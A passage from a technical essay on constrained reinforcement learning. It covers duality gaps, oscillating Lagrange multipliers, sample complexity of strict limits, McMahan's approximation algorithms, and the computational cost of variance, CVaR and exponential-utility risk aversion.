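No entry can be lower than 240. The lottery's average cost is exactly 50, so its net penalty is zero and it scores 240 at every multiplier, and the best policy at that multiplier scores at least as much. Every multiplier therefore gives an upper bound on the average reward the constrained agent can get. Finding the multiplier with the lowest bound is called the dual problem. Here that multiplier is 4, and its bound is 240, which the lottery achieves. The multiplier also shows that one more unit of budget would raise the average reward by 4.

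The problem has zero duality gap when the lowest bound equals the best achievable reward. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) showed that this holds, under suitable conditions, for expected-cost limits in problems with countably many states. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved it for continuous states and actions, assuming bounded rewards and Slater's condition, which requires that some policy stay strictly within every limit.

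The proof depends on choosing between policies at random. If one policy earns 160 at a cost of 30 and another earns 280 at a cost of 60, randomizing between them can achieve, on average, any combination on the straight line between them, including 240 at a cost of 50. The graph of best reward against budget is therefore concave, so each point on it maximizes reward minus cost times some Lagrange multiplier.

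When policies must be deterministic, the best plan that satisfies the constraint can fall below the line that randomized policies achieve. The plan worth 220 is 20 below that line, and no Lagrange multiplier makes it the best choice, because it beats accepting all three jobs only if the multiplier is at least 6 and beats accepting the first two only if the multiplier is at most 3. This is why Lagrangian methods do not solve the knapsack problem.

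With a single budget, the extra computation is modest. Raising the multiplier never raises the best policy's average cost, so the planner can find the right multiplier by repeatedly halving an interval. Twenty halvings, each using one round of backward induction, shrink the interval by a factor of about a million. The planner then mixes the best policies from the interval's two ends. In the example with 1,000 states, this takes about 20 billion operations, compared with one billion for the unconstrained agent.

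Paternain and colleagues caution that their theorem does not by itself provide a practical method, because finding the best policy for a given Lagrange multiplier can be intractable when the policies are general enough. An unconstrained rival gains no advantage from this difficulty, because it has to solve the same kind of problem. They also show that a sufficiently flexible neural network makes the duality gap as small as desired.

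Uncertainty about the environment can reopen the duality gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the agent must allow for a range of transition probabilities, and the gap stays positive unless that range shrinks to a single value. Designers who want a limit to hold even if their model is somewhat wrong therefore can't rely on Lagrange multipliers alone.

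### What the price leaves undecided

At a price of 4, the third job earns 120 and the charge for it is 30 × 4 = 120. An agent that maximizes reward minus the charge is therefore indifferent between accepting the job always, never, or with probability 2/3. If it always accepts, it spends 60 in every run, so knowing the right price is not enough to keep the agent within budget.

This happens whenever the best constrained policy has to be random. Every ordinary MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, so with the right Lagrange multiplier some deterministic policy must tie with the random one. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, any strategy wins as often as it loses, but only an equal mix is safe if the opponent can change strategy in response.

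*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the right Lagrange multipliers are almost useless for choosing a policy. A robot moves between a base and two sites. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site, and its objective is to spend as much of the remaining time as possible at the base. From the base it has to go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. The best policy chooses between the two available options with equal probability everywhere. If the constraints are replaced by a reward for time at each site, weighted by that site's multiplier, the robot either returns to base as often as it can or stays at one site forever, unless both multipliers equal exactly 1. Then every policy is optimal, including those that never visit one of the sites.

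### Why learned prices oscillate

Most learning algorithms for constrained problems adjust the policy and the price together, and are known as primal-dual methods. After each round they raise the price if the agent overspent and lower it if the agent underspent:

new λ = max(0, λ + η · (cost − B)),

where η sets how quickly the price reacts. Suppose η is 0.02 in the job example, the price starts at 3.7, and the agent always takes whatever is best at the current price.

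| Price | Jobs accepted | Reward | Cost | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | All three | 280 | 60 | 3.9 |
| 3.9 | All three | 280 | 60 | 4.1 |
| 4.1 | First and second | 160 | 30 | 3.7 |

The multiplier cycles forever instead of settling at 4. Over each cycle, the agent earns 240 and spends 50 on average, the same as the lottery. But a developer who stops training and deploys the latest policy gets either one that always spends 60 or one that earns only 160.

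Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the usual guarantees for primal-dual methods apply only to a mixture of all the policies produced during training. To use the mixture, the developer has to store every policy and draw one at random, and any of them may violate the limit badly. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026), practitioners deploy the final policy anyway because that is easier.

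Delay makes the swings larger. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the policy violates its constraints if the multiplier adjusts too slowly. The policy can also lag behind the multiplier. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues trained a primal-dual agent on the robot problem, one multiplier passed the critical value of 1 after about 382,000 training rollouts, but it kept rising until the policy switched at about 390,000.

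*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) treats this as a control problem. The usual multiplier update adds up past overspending, as an integral controller does, and such controllers tend to overshoot. The paper's method adds one term that responds to current overspending and another that responds to how fast it is changing, which damps the swings. If the policy changes gradually, this damping can help the probability of accepting the third job settle near 2/3. An agent that jumps to the best plan for each multiplier value would still switch between two plans.

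Other remedies break the tie. Lu and colleagues pay the agent a small bonus for randomness, measured by the entropy of its choices and multiplied by a weight τ. The best probability p of accepting the third job then satisfies

log(p / (1 − p)) = (120 − 30λ) / τ.

Each multiplier now leads to exactly one policy. With τ = 3, the agent accepts the job half the time at a multiplier of 4 and two thirds of the time at about 3.93. The bonus also makes it skip each of the other two jobs in roughly one run in a thousand, which loses a little reward. An augmented Lagrangian, proposed in the 2026 paper of that name, instead adds a penalty based on the square of the constraint violation. At a multiplier of 4, this favours an average cost of exactly 50.

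These repairs take extra training. Lu and colleagues prove that their simplest method brings both the lost reward and the violation below ε within a number of policy updates that grows roughly as 1/ε⁵. The bound grows only as 1/ε³·⁵ if training begins with a good policy, found by first solving the problem at the starting multiplier to high accuracy. For a version that nearly solves the problem at each multiplier before changing it, the bound grows as about 1/ε². Halving ε multiplies these three bounds by about 32, 11 and 4. An earlier guarantee for problems with a fixed number of steps grew as 1/ε¹⁰. These are worst-case upper bounds, so they aren't a good guide to typical training runs, but their rapid improvement suggests that much of the apparent need for extra training came from the analysis.

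Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead keep adjusting the prices after deployment. Their agent observes the current price as part of its state and learns what to do at every price. In the job example, it would keep repeating the three-round cycle. This gives a stronger guarantee than the lottery. Because the price tracks past overspending, the agent's total spending never exceeds the cumulative budget of 50 per round by more than 20 units, however many rounds it plays. With independent draws, the total after 10,000 rounds would typically be about 1,400 units above or below budget. Both agents still spend 60 in two thirds of their rounds.

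In a larger test, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues required an agent to watch four regions for at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

### How much data a strict limit needs

A planner knows the probabilities in its environment, but a learner has to estimate them, so a policy with an estimated average cost of 50 may have a true average of 51. Researchers therefore distinguish relaxed feasibility, which permits a small excess ε, from strict feasibility, which permits none. Both limit only the average cost, so even a strictly feasible policy may exceed the budget in a particular run.

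Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, worked out how much data each requires when the learner can query a simulator. Rewards and costs at each step lie between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ below 1 shrinks later ones, so no total exceeds 1/(1 − γ). Up to constants and logarithms, the number of queries needed to come within ε of the best reward is:

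| Requirement | Queries |
|---|---|
| No constraint | S·A / ((1 − γ)³ε²) |
| Relaxed feasibility | S·A / ((1 − γ)³ε²) |
| Strict feasibility | S·A / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) |

The slack ζ is the amount by which the most cautious policy can stay inside the limit. Under relaxed feasibility, the constraint doesn't change the order of growth of the data required. Under strict feasibility, it multiplies the data required by 1/((1 − γ)ζ)², the square of the ratio of the largest possible total to the slack. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible total is 100, so a slack of 50 means about 4 times as much data, and a slack of 10 about 100 times. Vaswani and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid this factor in the worst case.

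The factor arises because a careful learner aims for a slightly tighter limit than the real one, to leave room for errors in its estimates. The price of the budget determines how much reward this margin costs. In the job example, aiming for 49 instead of 50 lowers the lottery's reward by 4, to 236. When there is little slack the price can be very high, so the learner can afford only a tiny margin and needs very accurate estimates. (Without randomization, the same cut from 50 to 49 lowered the best reward by 40.)

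Later papers find the same pattern in other settings. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) covers agents that learn without a simulator, by acting in episodes of H steps. They need on the order of S·A·H³/ε² samples under relaxed feasibility, which again matches unconstrained learning, and S·A·H⁵/(ε²ζ²) under strict feasibility. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) also tightens the limit to achieve strict feasibility, and its bound also grows as 1/ζ². A developer who insists on strict feasibility can therefore fall behind a less careful rival by needing more data, which the NP-hardness results do not measure, but this happens mainly when the limit is close to the tightest that any policy could meet.

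### A limit that holds after every history

Gan and Mandal's subprocess-constrained MDPs limit expected future cost after every possible history, which is stricter than limiting the overall average. For example, if a robot enters a crowd, runs without crowds can't offset a high risk of collision there.

Each state has its own threshold for future cost. In the paper's small example, the threshold is 0 in one starting state, s₁, and 1 in the other, s₂. It is also 1 in s₃, where the agent can take the rewarding action, which has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The agent reaches s₃ one step after the start, so both are discounted to γ when measured from the start.

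A stationary policy, which depends only on the current state, can never take the action and earns 0. An agent that remembers where it started takes the action in half of all runs and earns γ/2, or 0.45 if γ is 0.9. A single limit of γ/2 on overall expected cost would let a stationary policy take the action half the time. It would also earn γ/2, but its expected future cost after s₁ would be γ/2 when it should be zero.

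Gan and Mandal encode logical formulas as environments to prove that finding even a near-best stationary policy is NP-hard. Each clause of the formula leads to states for the variables it mentions, and the agent's behaviour in a variable's state stands for "true" or "false". A stationary policy must behave the same way in that state whichever clause led there, so it collects the full reward only if its choices form one assignment that satisfies every clause. An agent with memory can treat a variable as true after one clause and false after another, so it doesn't need a consistent assignment, and the difficulty in this proof therefore comes from the ban on memory.

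Memory creates a problem of its own, since the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Value-set iteration avoids listing them. Where backward induction stores one number per state, the best future reward, this method stores the set of all pairs (future reward, future cost) that an acceptable policy can achieve from that state. In the example:

- From s₃, the agent can achieve every pair on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), by taking the rewarding action with some probability.
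- From s₂, it can achieve the same pairs multiplied by γ, so the line runs from (0, 0) to (γ, γ).
- From s₁, only (0, 0) survives, because every other pair has a future cost above zero.

The agent chooses its actions by tracking a target pair. If it starts in s₂, its target is (γ, γ), which becomes (1, 1) at s₃, so it takes the rewarding action. If it starts in s₁, its target stays at (0, 0), so it does not take that action.

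In larger environments with loops, the planner starts by giving each state a square big enough to contain every conceivable pair. It then repeatedly removes pairs that break the state's threshold, or that no choice of actions can produce from the pairs still available in the next states. The sets can only shrink, and they converge to the achievable ones. The planner must start with large sets because empty sets would also pass the test.

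The exact sets may develop exponentially many corners, so Gan and Mandal round them to a grid with spacing (1 − γ) · min(ε, δ/2), where ε is the reward the agent may lose and δ is the amount by which it may exceed each threshold. A linear program checks each grid point. Every iteration that changes anything removes at least one point, so the process ends. For a fixed γ, the running time is polynomial in the size of the environment, 1/ε and 1/δ.

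This result strengthens the reply to the argument because it shows that a guarantee stronger than a limit on the overall average can still be tractable. But that guarantee doesn't enforce a hard budget. In the job example, limiting expected future cost to 50 at every step would still permit the lottery that spends 60 in two runs out of three, because the limit ignores what the agent has already spent.

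A polynomial-time algorithm can also take a long time to run. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, the grid has about four million points for each state. Each additional kind of cost adds a dimension to the grid, so two kinds of cost would require about eight billion points per state for the same accuracy. Gan and Mandal wrote a program that searches only for the corners of each set, and it finished after 37 rounds on an environment with 4 states and 5 actions.

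## What approximation buys and what it costs

A second reply to the argument is to keep the hard limits and the deterministic policies but not require the exact optimum. The planner can accept slightly less reward than the best safe policy earns, or it can let the agent go slightly over budget. Either approximation can make planning possible in polynomial time, but the two work for different kinds of limit and give the designer different guarantees.

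### Settling for slightly less reward

McMahan's 2024 algorithm stays within the budget and approximates only the reward. It handles a single expected-cost, almost-sure, or anytime limit. For expected-cost limits, it had been an open question for nearly 25 years whether a fast algorithm could come close to the best deterministic policy.

The algorithm turns the problem around. Instead of seeking the highest reward within the budget, it seeks the lowest cost at which the agent can earn a given reward. For the three jobs, the answers are:

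| Reward demanded | Cheapest plan | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 60 | First | 10 |
| Up to 100 | Second | 20 |
| Up to 160 | First and second | 30 |
| Up to 180 | First and third | 40 |
| Up to 220 | Second and third | 50 |
| Up to 280 | All three | 60 |

The largest demand that the agent can meet for 50 or less is 220, so 220 is the best reward within the budget.

In a larger environment the planner cannot list every plan, so it attaches a demand to each state and works backwards. A state s with demand v means that the agent must earn at least v on average from there on. When the agent takes action a, it also chooses a demand v_{s′} for every state it might reach next, subject to

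r(s, a) + Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) · v_{s′} ≥ v.

If the agent then meets the demand of whichever state it reaches, it also meets v. The planner picks the lowest-cost combination of actions and demands that satisfies this inequality. It averages the costs of the possible next states for an expected-cost limit and takes the highest for an almost-sure limit.

These demands solve the earlier puzzle of the two sites, where a coin toss decides whether the agent is offered a job paying 100 at A or one paying 120 at B. Either job costs 60, and the average cost may not exceed 30. To get an average reward of 60, the planner can demand 0 at A and 120 at B, for an average cost of 30. If it demanded 100 at A, it would still need 20 from B, and the agent cannot earn 20 there without taking the whole job. The average cost would then be 60, which is over the limit, so the planner chooses the first option. An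 agent that arrives at A with a demand of zero refuses the job without needing to know what B pays.

Choosing the demands is itself a knapsack problem, because a higher demand at any next state adds both reward and cost. With 100 possible next states and 50 possible demands for each, there are 50¹⁰⁰ combinations. The algorithm avoids listing them by considering one next state at a time. It tracks only the total reward from the demands chosen so far, and for each possible total it finds the lowest-cost way to choose the remaining demands.

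There can still be exponentially many totals, so the last step is rounding. The algorithm rounds every demand and every running total down to a multiple of

δ = ε / (H(S + 1) + 1).

Rounding can lose up to S + 1 of these small amounts at each of the H steps and one more at the start, so the policy earns at most ε less than the best one. Rounding does not change the costs, so the policy stays within the budget.

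In a simplified version, suppose the planner rounds each of the three jobs' rewards down to a multiple of 60. The second job's reward drops from 100 to 60, so the first and third jobs appear to be worth the same as the second and third, 180 in total. The planner chooses the cheaper pair and earns 180, 40 less than it could have earned. Rounding to multiples of 20 would lose nothing, because all three rewards are multiples of 20.

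The running time is on the order of H⁷·S⁵·A·(r_max/ε)³, where r_max is the largest reward for a single action, so the algorithm is an FPTAS as long as r_max is not exponentially large. A variant for nonnegative rewards guarantees a 1 − ε fraction of the best reward, and its running time depends on the rewards and probabilities only through their logarithms. McMahan notes that conditions like these are unavoidable.

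### Going slightly over budget

McMahan's 2025 algorithm instead returns a policy that earns at least as much reward as the best policy satisfying the limits, but that may exceed each limit by up to ε. This is a bicriteria approximation with zero permitted loss of reward.

The algorithm uses the allowances described earlier, which the agent divides among the possible next states. To make the division manageable, the planner rounds costs up to a multiple of a small unit ℓ, then raises the budget by enough to cover the largest possible rounding error. Every plan that meets the true budget still passes, so the planner never misses the best of them. Some plans that slightly exceed the true budget also pass, and the planner may pick one if it earns more.

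To handle chance constraints, the planner also adds the running cost to the state and assigns a penalty of 1 to each run that ends over budget. The expected penalty is then the probability of going over budget, which the planner can limit like any other expected cost. But the tolerance ε now applies to both the budget and the probability. If a designer asks that at most a share δ of runs exceed B, the resulting policy ensures only that at most a share δ + ε exceed B + ε.

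The algorithm can also combine different kinds of limits. McMahan gives the example of a vehicle that must never run out of fuel, must keep its average carbon dioxide emissions below a cap, and must have only a small probability of heavy wear.

Three lower bounds show that an algorithm cannot promise much more than this unless P = NP:

- Some overrun is unavoidable for chance constraints and for two or more limits, because finding any deterministic policy that meets them exactly is already NP-hard.
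- The costs must not be exponentially large. McMahan and Zhu prove that otherwise, for any fixed ε, finding a policy with the best reward and an overrun of at most ε is NP-hard. When costs run to 30 digits, permission to overspend by one unit makes the problem no easier.
- The number of limits must stay fixed. If it grows even as fast as some root of the problem's size, McMahan shows that finding a policy within ε of every limit is NP-hard.

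McMahan calls these bounds "matching" because they rule out stronger guarantees, but they do not show that either algorithm is as fast as possible. McMahan's 2024 paper leaves open whether a faster FPTAS exists.

### Why the two results are compatible

The algorithms in the 2024 and 2025 papers differ in what they allow the planner to miss. That is why the 2024 paper can call chance constraints, and problems with more than one limit, "provably inapproximable" while the 2025 paper approximates both. McMahan's doctoral dissertation, *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2025), presents the two algorithms in consecutive chapters.

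| | 2024 algorithm | 2025 algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Up to ε below the best | At least the best |
| Budget | Met exactly | Exceeded by at most ε |
| Limits covered | One expected-cost, almost-sure or anytime limit | Any fixed number of limits, including chance constraints |

For chance constraints and pairs of limits, the hard part is finding any compliant policy, so accepting less reward doesn't make planning easier, but allowing a small overrun does. The three compulsory jobs from the earlier example cause 10, 20 and 40 units of wear and must go to two machines, each with a cap of 35. No assignment keeps both machines within their caps. With a tolerance of 5, the planner can put the 40-unit job on one machine and the other two jobs on the second. Splitting a list of numbers into two exactly equal halves is NP-hard, but the problem becomes easy if the halves only need to be nearly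 equal.

Even exact compliance with a chance constraint is sometimes tractable. *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* (2022) gives an FPTAS that covers chance constraints in environments where each action can lead to only a few states and no two states share a successor. It finds the lowest risk at which the agent can reach each reward target, much as McMahan's later algorithm finds the lowest cost. The inapproximability result is therefore about the worst case and doesn't apply to some environments with simple structure.

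### How long polynomial time can be

In a small environment with 10 steps (H), 100 states (S) and 10 actions (A), backward induction without constraints needs H·S²·A operations, or one million. A computer doing a billion operations per second finishes in a millisecond.

Before it rounds the allowances themselves, the 2025 algorithm with one limit has a bound of H²·S³·A·b²·k operations, where b is the number of allowances it considers and k is the number of rounding steps that fit into the cost range, the difference between the most and the least expensive action. With b and k both at 100, this comes to 10¹⁵ operations, a billion times as many as backward induction, and would take about 12 days. The accuracy would also be worthless, because with only 100 rounding steps the errors could add up to about ten times the cost range, which is the most by which the total costs of two ten-step runs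 can differ.

The paper's main theorem for environments with finitely many states chooses the rounding finely enough to guarantee an overrun of at most ε. For m limits, its bound is

H^(6m+1) · S^(4m+2) · A · (cost range/ε)^(3m).

With one limit and a tolerance as large as the cost range of a single action, the bound for the small environment is 10²⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years. Each additional limit multiplies the bound by 10¹⁴, so planning for a vehicle with three limits would be far from feasible even in an environment this small. Chance constraints increase the bound further, because the planner must add the running cost to the state, which makes S larger.

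The next table compares the algorithms in the same environment, ignoring constant factors. It sets ε to the cost range, except for the 2024 algorithm, where ε is the largest single reward.

| Method | Bound on running time | Multiple of unconstrained planning |
|---|---|---|
| Backward induction without limits | H·S²·A | 1 |
| McMahan and Zhu, one anytime limit | H⁵·S²·A·(cost range/ε)² | 10⁴ |
| McMahan's 2024 algorithm, one limit | H⁷·S⁵·A·(r_max/ε)³ | 10¹² |
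| McMahan's 2025 algorithm, one limit | H⁷·S⁶·A·(cost range/ε)³ | 10¹⁴ |

All of these are upper bounds, and nobody has measured a slowdown of 10¹⁴. The larger two assume that every action might lead to any of the 100 states and that the rounding errors all go in the same direction. McMahan and Zhu's bound is lower because, under an anytime limit, the agent only has to consider how much of its budget it has already used. It doesn't have to divide a budget among possible futures, so the powers of S disappear. For a problem that both algorithms cover, McMahan and Zhu's bound gives about ten seconds, while the 2025 bound gives 3,000 years.

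Few running times have been measured, but they are much more encouraging. McMahan and Zhu ran their approximation on problems like the job example, with random rewards and costs. It planned for 100 jobs in 2 seconds when the agent could exceed its budget by 10%, and in under a millisecond when the agent could spend up to twice its budget. These problems have one state and two actions, and the budget of 100 was large enough to cover every job, so the test measures the size of the planner's table and gives little evidence about difficult choices.

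In an early version of the 2025 paper, McMahan compared three methods on knapsack problems: the bicriteria algorithm, a textbook FPTAS, and a learned function that sets the allowances. All three found high-value plans. The learned function was the fastest and exceeded the budget the most, while the FPTAS was the slowest and never exceeded it. The bicriteria algorithm fell between them in speed and almost always stayed within the budget. McMahan gave no figures, and the published version omits the comparison.

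The reply therefore refutes the inference from NP-hardness that a safe agent cannot get close to the best safe reward. It doesn't show that the extra computation is small. For one environment and one anytime limit, the proven multiples of computation range from ten thousand to a hundred trillion, depending on the algorithm, and the true multiple could be lower than both.

### Planning for a smaller budget

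With a budget of 50 and a tolerance of 10, the planner may accept all three jobs, which cost 60. It then reports a reward of 280, more than any plan within the budget can earn. An agent that plans this way does as well as an unconstrained rival, but only because it exceeds its budget.

McMahan and Zhu restore compliance by subtracting the tolerance from the budget before planning. With a budget of 50 and a tolerance of 10, the algorithm plans for 40, so the agent stays within 50 even if it exceeds the plan's limit by the full tolerance. But the guaranteed reward is then only 180, the best available within 40, rather than 220, the best available within 50. The algorithm might still return the plan worth 220, since that plan uses exactly 50, but it isn't guaranteed to.

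A smaller tolerance doesn't improve this guarantee, because even a budget of 49 rules out the plan worth 220. The loss can also be much worse. If the only available job needed the whole budget of 50, any reduction in the budget would lower the guaranteed reward to zero, however large the job's reward. McMahan and Zhu prove that planning for a smaller budget can be arbitrarily bad in this sense.

When the agent may randomize, the reward lost by tightening a limit on expected cost shrinks with the margin, as it did in the lottery over the three jobs. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) proves a bound of this kind for learners with several limits, in which the loss from tightening is proportional to the margin and to the Lagrange multiplier.

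A planner can also stay compliant by rounding in the cautious direction. For chance constraints, Lu and Yi round the budget down and the costs up, so any plan that passes the rounded test also meets the true limit. They note that the test can reject a good plan whose cost often falls just below the limit, even when the planner knows the environment perfectly. On the three jobs, a grid of 20 units lowers the budget to 40 and raises the costs to 20, 20 and 40. The best plan that passes takes the first two jobs and earns 160. A grid of 10 units leaves the budget and costs unchanged, so the plan worth 220 still passes.

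Experiments can show how much reward an agent typically loses by planning for a smaller budget. McMahan and Zhu compared their two methods on random problems with 10 to 50 jobs, a tolerance of 10%, and budgets of 0.1 and 10. One method could exceed the budget and earned at least as much as the best compliant plan, while the other planned for a smaller budget and always complied. The two earned similar rewards even in the trials where they differed most, so the compliant method must have come close to the best compliant reward. Large losses probably require a few big jobs that fit the budget almost exactly, as in the three-job example.

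### Which overruns a designer can accept

If a delivery company budgets 1,000 for fuel and spends 1,010, it loses 10. The harm is proportional to the overrun, and the company can keep a small reserve to cover it. For budgets like this, the bicriteria algorithm gives up almost nothing. The same is true of limits chosen as round numbers, since a designer who caps a robot's wear at 50 hours doesn't expect a disaster at 50.5.

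If a catastrophe counts as one unit against a budget of zero, a tolerance of 1 allows the agent to cause one. Under an almost-sure limit, lowering the tolerance to one half rules this out, because a single catastrophe would exceed it. An absolute ban doesn't need an approximation algorithm, since backward induction can exclude every action that could lead to the catastrophe, provided that some safe course of action remains.

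Approximation becomes a problem when every useful action carries some risk and the designer has to allow a small probability of disaster. Suppose the limit is 0.1%. A tolerance ε of one percentage point raises the permitted risk to 1.1%, eleven times the limit. Keeping the risk to 0.11% requires a tolerance a hundred times smaller. Since the 2025 bound grows at least as fast as the cube of 1/ε, this raises the bound by a factor of at least a million.

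The designer can often avoid the overrun, though, by choosing a different algorithm. If a catastrophe can happen at most once in a run, its probability equals the expected number of catastrophes, so the limit on risk is an ordinary limit on expected cost. A linear program then finds the best randomized policy exactly. For a deterministic policy, McMahan's 2024 algorithm keeps the risk at or below 0.1% and gives up only a little reward.

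This also works when the catastrophe depends on a running total, such as a machine that breaks once its wear passes 55 units. If the agent measures wear in whole units, the planner can add the wear so far to the state and treat the breakdown as a single event. Doing so multiplies the number of states by about 56 and has the same drawbacks as the table indexed by remaining budget. The original difficulty returns for a deterministic agent that has to meet several risk limits exactly, because the 2024 algorithm handles only one limit.

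## Which forms of risk aversion are cheap to plan with

Designers who have no budget in mind can make an agent risk-averse by changing what it maximizes. The agent might limit the variance of its total reward, maximize its CVaR, or maximize the expected value of an exponential utility function. Exact planning for variance or CVaR can be NP-hard, while planning for exponential utility takes about as much computation as planning for average reward.

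### Variance

An agent with a variance limit tries to earn a high total reward on average while keeping that total predictable. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy earns at least a given average with at most a given variance, even if the agent can randomize and remembers everything that has happened.

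Their proof sets the variance limit to zero and, like the earlier proof for two anytime limits, uses the partition problem. For example, suppose a coin toss either ends the run with no reward or gives the agent the amounts 10, 20 and 30, each of which it must add to or subtract from its total. The variance is zero only if the agent always ends on zero, so it has to balance 30 against 10 and 20. Randomizing doesn't help, because every plan the agent might pick would also have to end on zero.

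The linear program for expected-cost limits doesn't work for variance, because variance equals E[W²] − (E[W])², where W is the total reward, and (E[W])² is not linear in the visit frequencies. Mannor and Tsitsiklis add the running total to the state, which makes E[W²] and E[W] each linear. Their exact and approximate algorithms are pseudopolynomial, so they are practical when rewards are small whole numbers. For some more restricted kinds of policy, the problem is strongly NP-hard, which means it stays hard even when all the numbers are small.

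A variance limit can make an agent give up reward without protecting it from bad outcomes, which is arguably a bigger drawback than the added computation. In one of Mannor and Tsitsiklis's examples, the agent can stop with nothing or take a step that pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, after which it may collect another 1. If the variance must be zero, the best policy is to take the step and collect the second reward only if the step paid 0, so the total is always 1. An agent that took the step and always collected the second reward would average 1.5 and never get less than 1. The variance limit therefore reduces the average reward by a third without improving the worst outcome.

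### CVaR

CVaR avoids this problem because it averages only the worst outcomes, so a lucky win never counts against the agent. But an agent that maximizes CVaR still has to know how much it has earned so far. Suppose it maximizes its average over the worst quarter of runs. It has just won either $100 or nothing, with equal probability, and can now take $40 for sure or toss a coin for $100. If it won nothing, it should take the $40, because tossing the coin would leave it with nothing in a quarter of all runs. If it won the $100, neither choice can put it in the worst quarter, so it might as well toss the coin, which pays more on average.

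A planner can handle this with one extra state variable. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, express CVaR as an optimization over a single number. In terms of reward, the average over the worst fraction q of outcomes is

max over η of [ η − (1/q) · E[max(0, η − W)] ].

Here η is a target, and the expectation is the average shortfall of the total below that target. For a fixed target, the planner only has to minimize this average shortfall. It includes the gap between the target and the reward earned so far in the state, runs backward induction on the enlarged problem, and then picks the best starting target.

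Suppose each action in the environment with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps pays a whole number of dollars from 0 to 10. The gap then has about 1,000 relevant values, so planning takes about a trillion operations instead of a billion. At a billion operations a second, that is about 17 minutes instead of one second. Measuring rewards in cents would raise the time to about 28 hours.

As with chance constraints, calculating CVaR exactly is NP-hard even when the agent has no choices to make, if the numbers can be arbitrarily long. Suppose each of n coin tosses adds either a known amount or nothing to the total, giving 2ⁿ equally likely results. The CVaR at q = j/2ⁿ is the average of the j lowest results, so multiplying it by j gives their sum, and subtracting the sum of the j − 1 lowest leaves the jth lowest result. A fast exact method for CVaR would therefore make it possible to find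 out, by binary search, whether any selection of the amounts adds up to a chosen number, which is an NP-hard problem.

Approximation is easier. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) estimates the CVaR of a given policy by keeping N representative values of the future reward for each state and action. The error is at most H²Δ/(2Nq), where H is the number of steps, Δ is the range of the reward for one step, and q is the fraction of worst outcomes being averaged. For a chain of 70 steps with a reward of 0 or 1 at each step, and N = 1,000, the bound is about 10 for the worst quarter of outcomes and 25 for the worst tenth, which is loose for a total that can't exceed 70. The actual errors in the paper's experiment were smaller but also grew with the square of the number of steps.

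An agent that focuses on a smaller tail also needs more runs to learn. Out of 10,000 runs, 1,000 fall in the worst tenth, but only 10 fall in the worst thousandth. If q is the fraction of runs in the tail, the agent needs runs in proportion to 1/q to get the same number of relevant observations. A risk-neutral rival learns something about its objective from every run, so an agent that focuses on very rare disasters is at a real disadvantage unless it has a simulator that can produce them on demand.

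Developers already use CVaR to train language models. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a CVaR-trained model earned a higher average reward on the least favourable prompts than every baseline, including a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) compares a single model trained to follow different CVaR levels with collections of models that each learned one level. If one model can cover the whole range, a developer doesn't have to pay for a separate training run at each level.

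### Why exponential utility is cheap

An agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) maximizes the expected value of

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is its wealth and α sets how strongly it dislikes risk. The certainty equivalent of a gamble X is the sure amount that the agent values as highly as the gamble:

CE(X) = −(1/α) · ln E[e^(−αX)].

An agent with α = 0.01 per dollar values a coin flip for $100 at about $38, although the flip pays $50 on average. If X is the payout, the expectation of e^(−αX) is 0.5 · e^(−1) + 0.5 · 1 = 0.684, and −100 · ln 0.684 is about 38.

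To see why planning is easy, split the agent's total into what it has already earned, the reward for its next action, and what it will earn later. The exponential of a sum is a product, so

e^(−α(past + next + later)) = e^(−α·past) · e^(−α·next) · e^(−α·later).

The first factor is the same for every action the agent could take now, so it can't change which action is best. The agent doesn't need to remember its past earnings, and the planner can use backward induction on the original states:

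V_h(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) − (1/α) · ln Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) · e^(−α·V_{h+1}(s′)) ]

The only difference from ordinary backward induction is that a certainty equivalent replaces the average over next states. In the environment with 1,000 states, the planner computes about a million exponentials and logarithms in addition to the usual billion operations, which probably adds a few percent to the total computation.

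The same recursion gives the value of two independent flips. After the first flip, the second is worth $38 whether the agent won or lost, so together they are worth about $76. Most other kinds of risk aversion lack this property. An agent that starts with nothing and whose utility is the square root of its wealth values one flip at $25 and two at about $73. It would take $30 rather than one flip, but it would take two flips rather than $60, so its choice depends on how many more flips it expects.

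Marthe and colleagues prove that, without discounting, the exponential family is the only one that backward induction can optimize exactly with a single value for each state and action. The family includes the ordinary average, which is the limit as α approaches zero. The theorem holds even for distributional reinforcement learning, in which the planner tracks the whole distribution of future rewards. It doesn't rule out optimizing other measures by enlarging the state, as planners do for CVaR.

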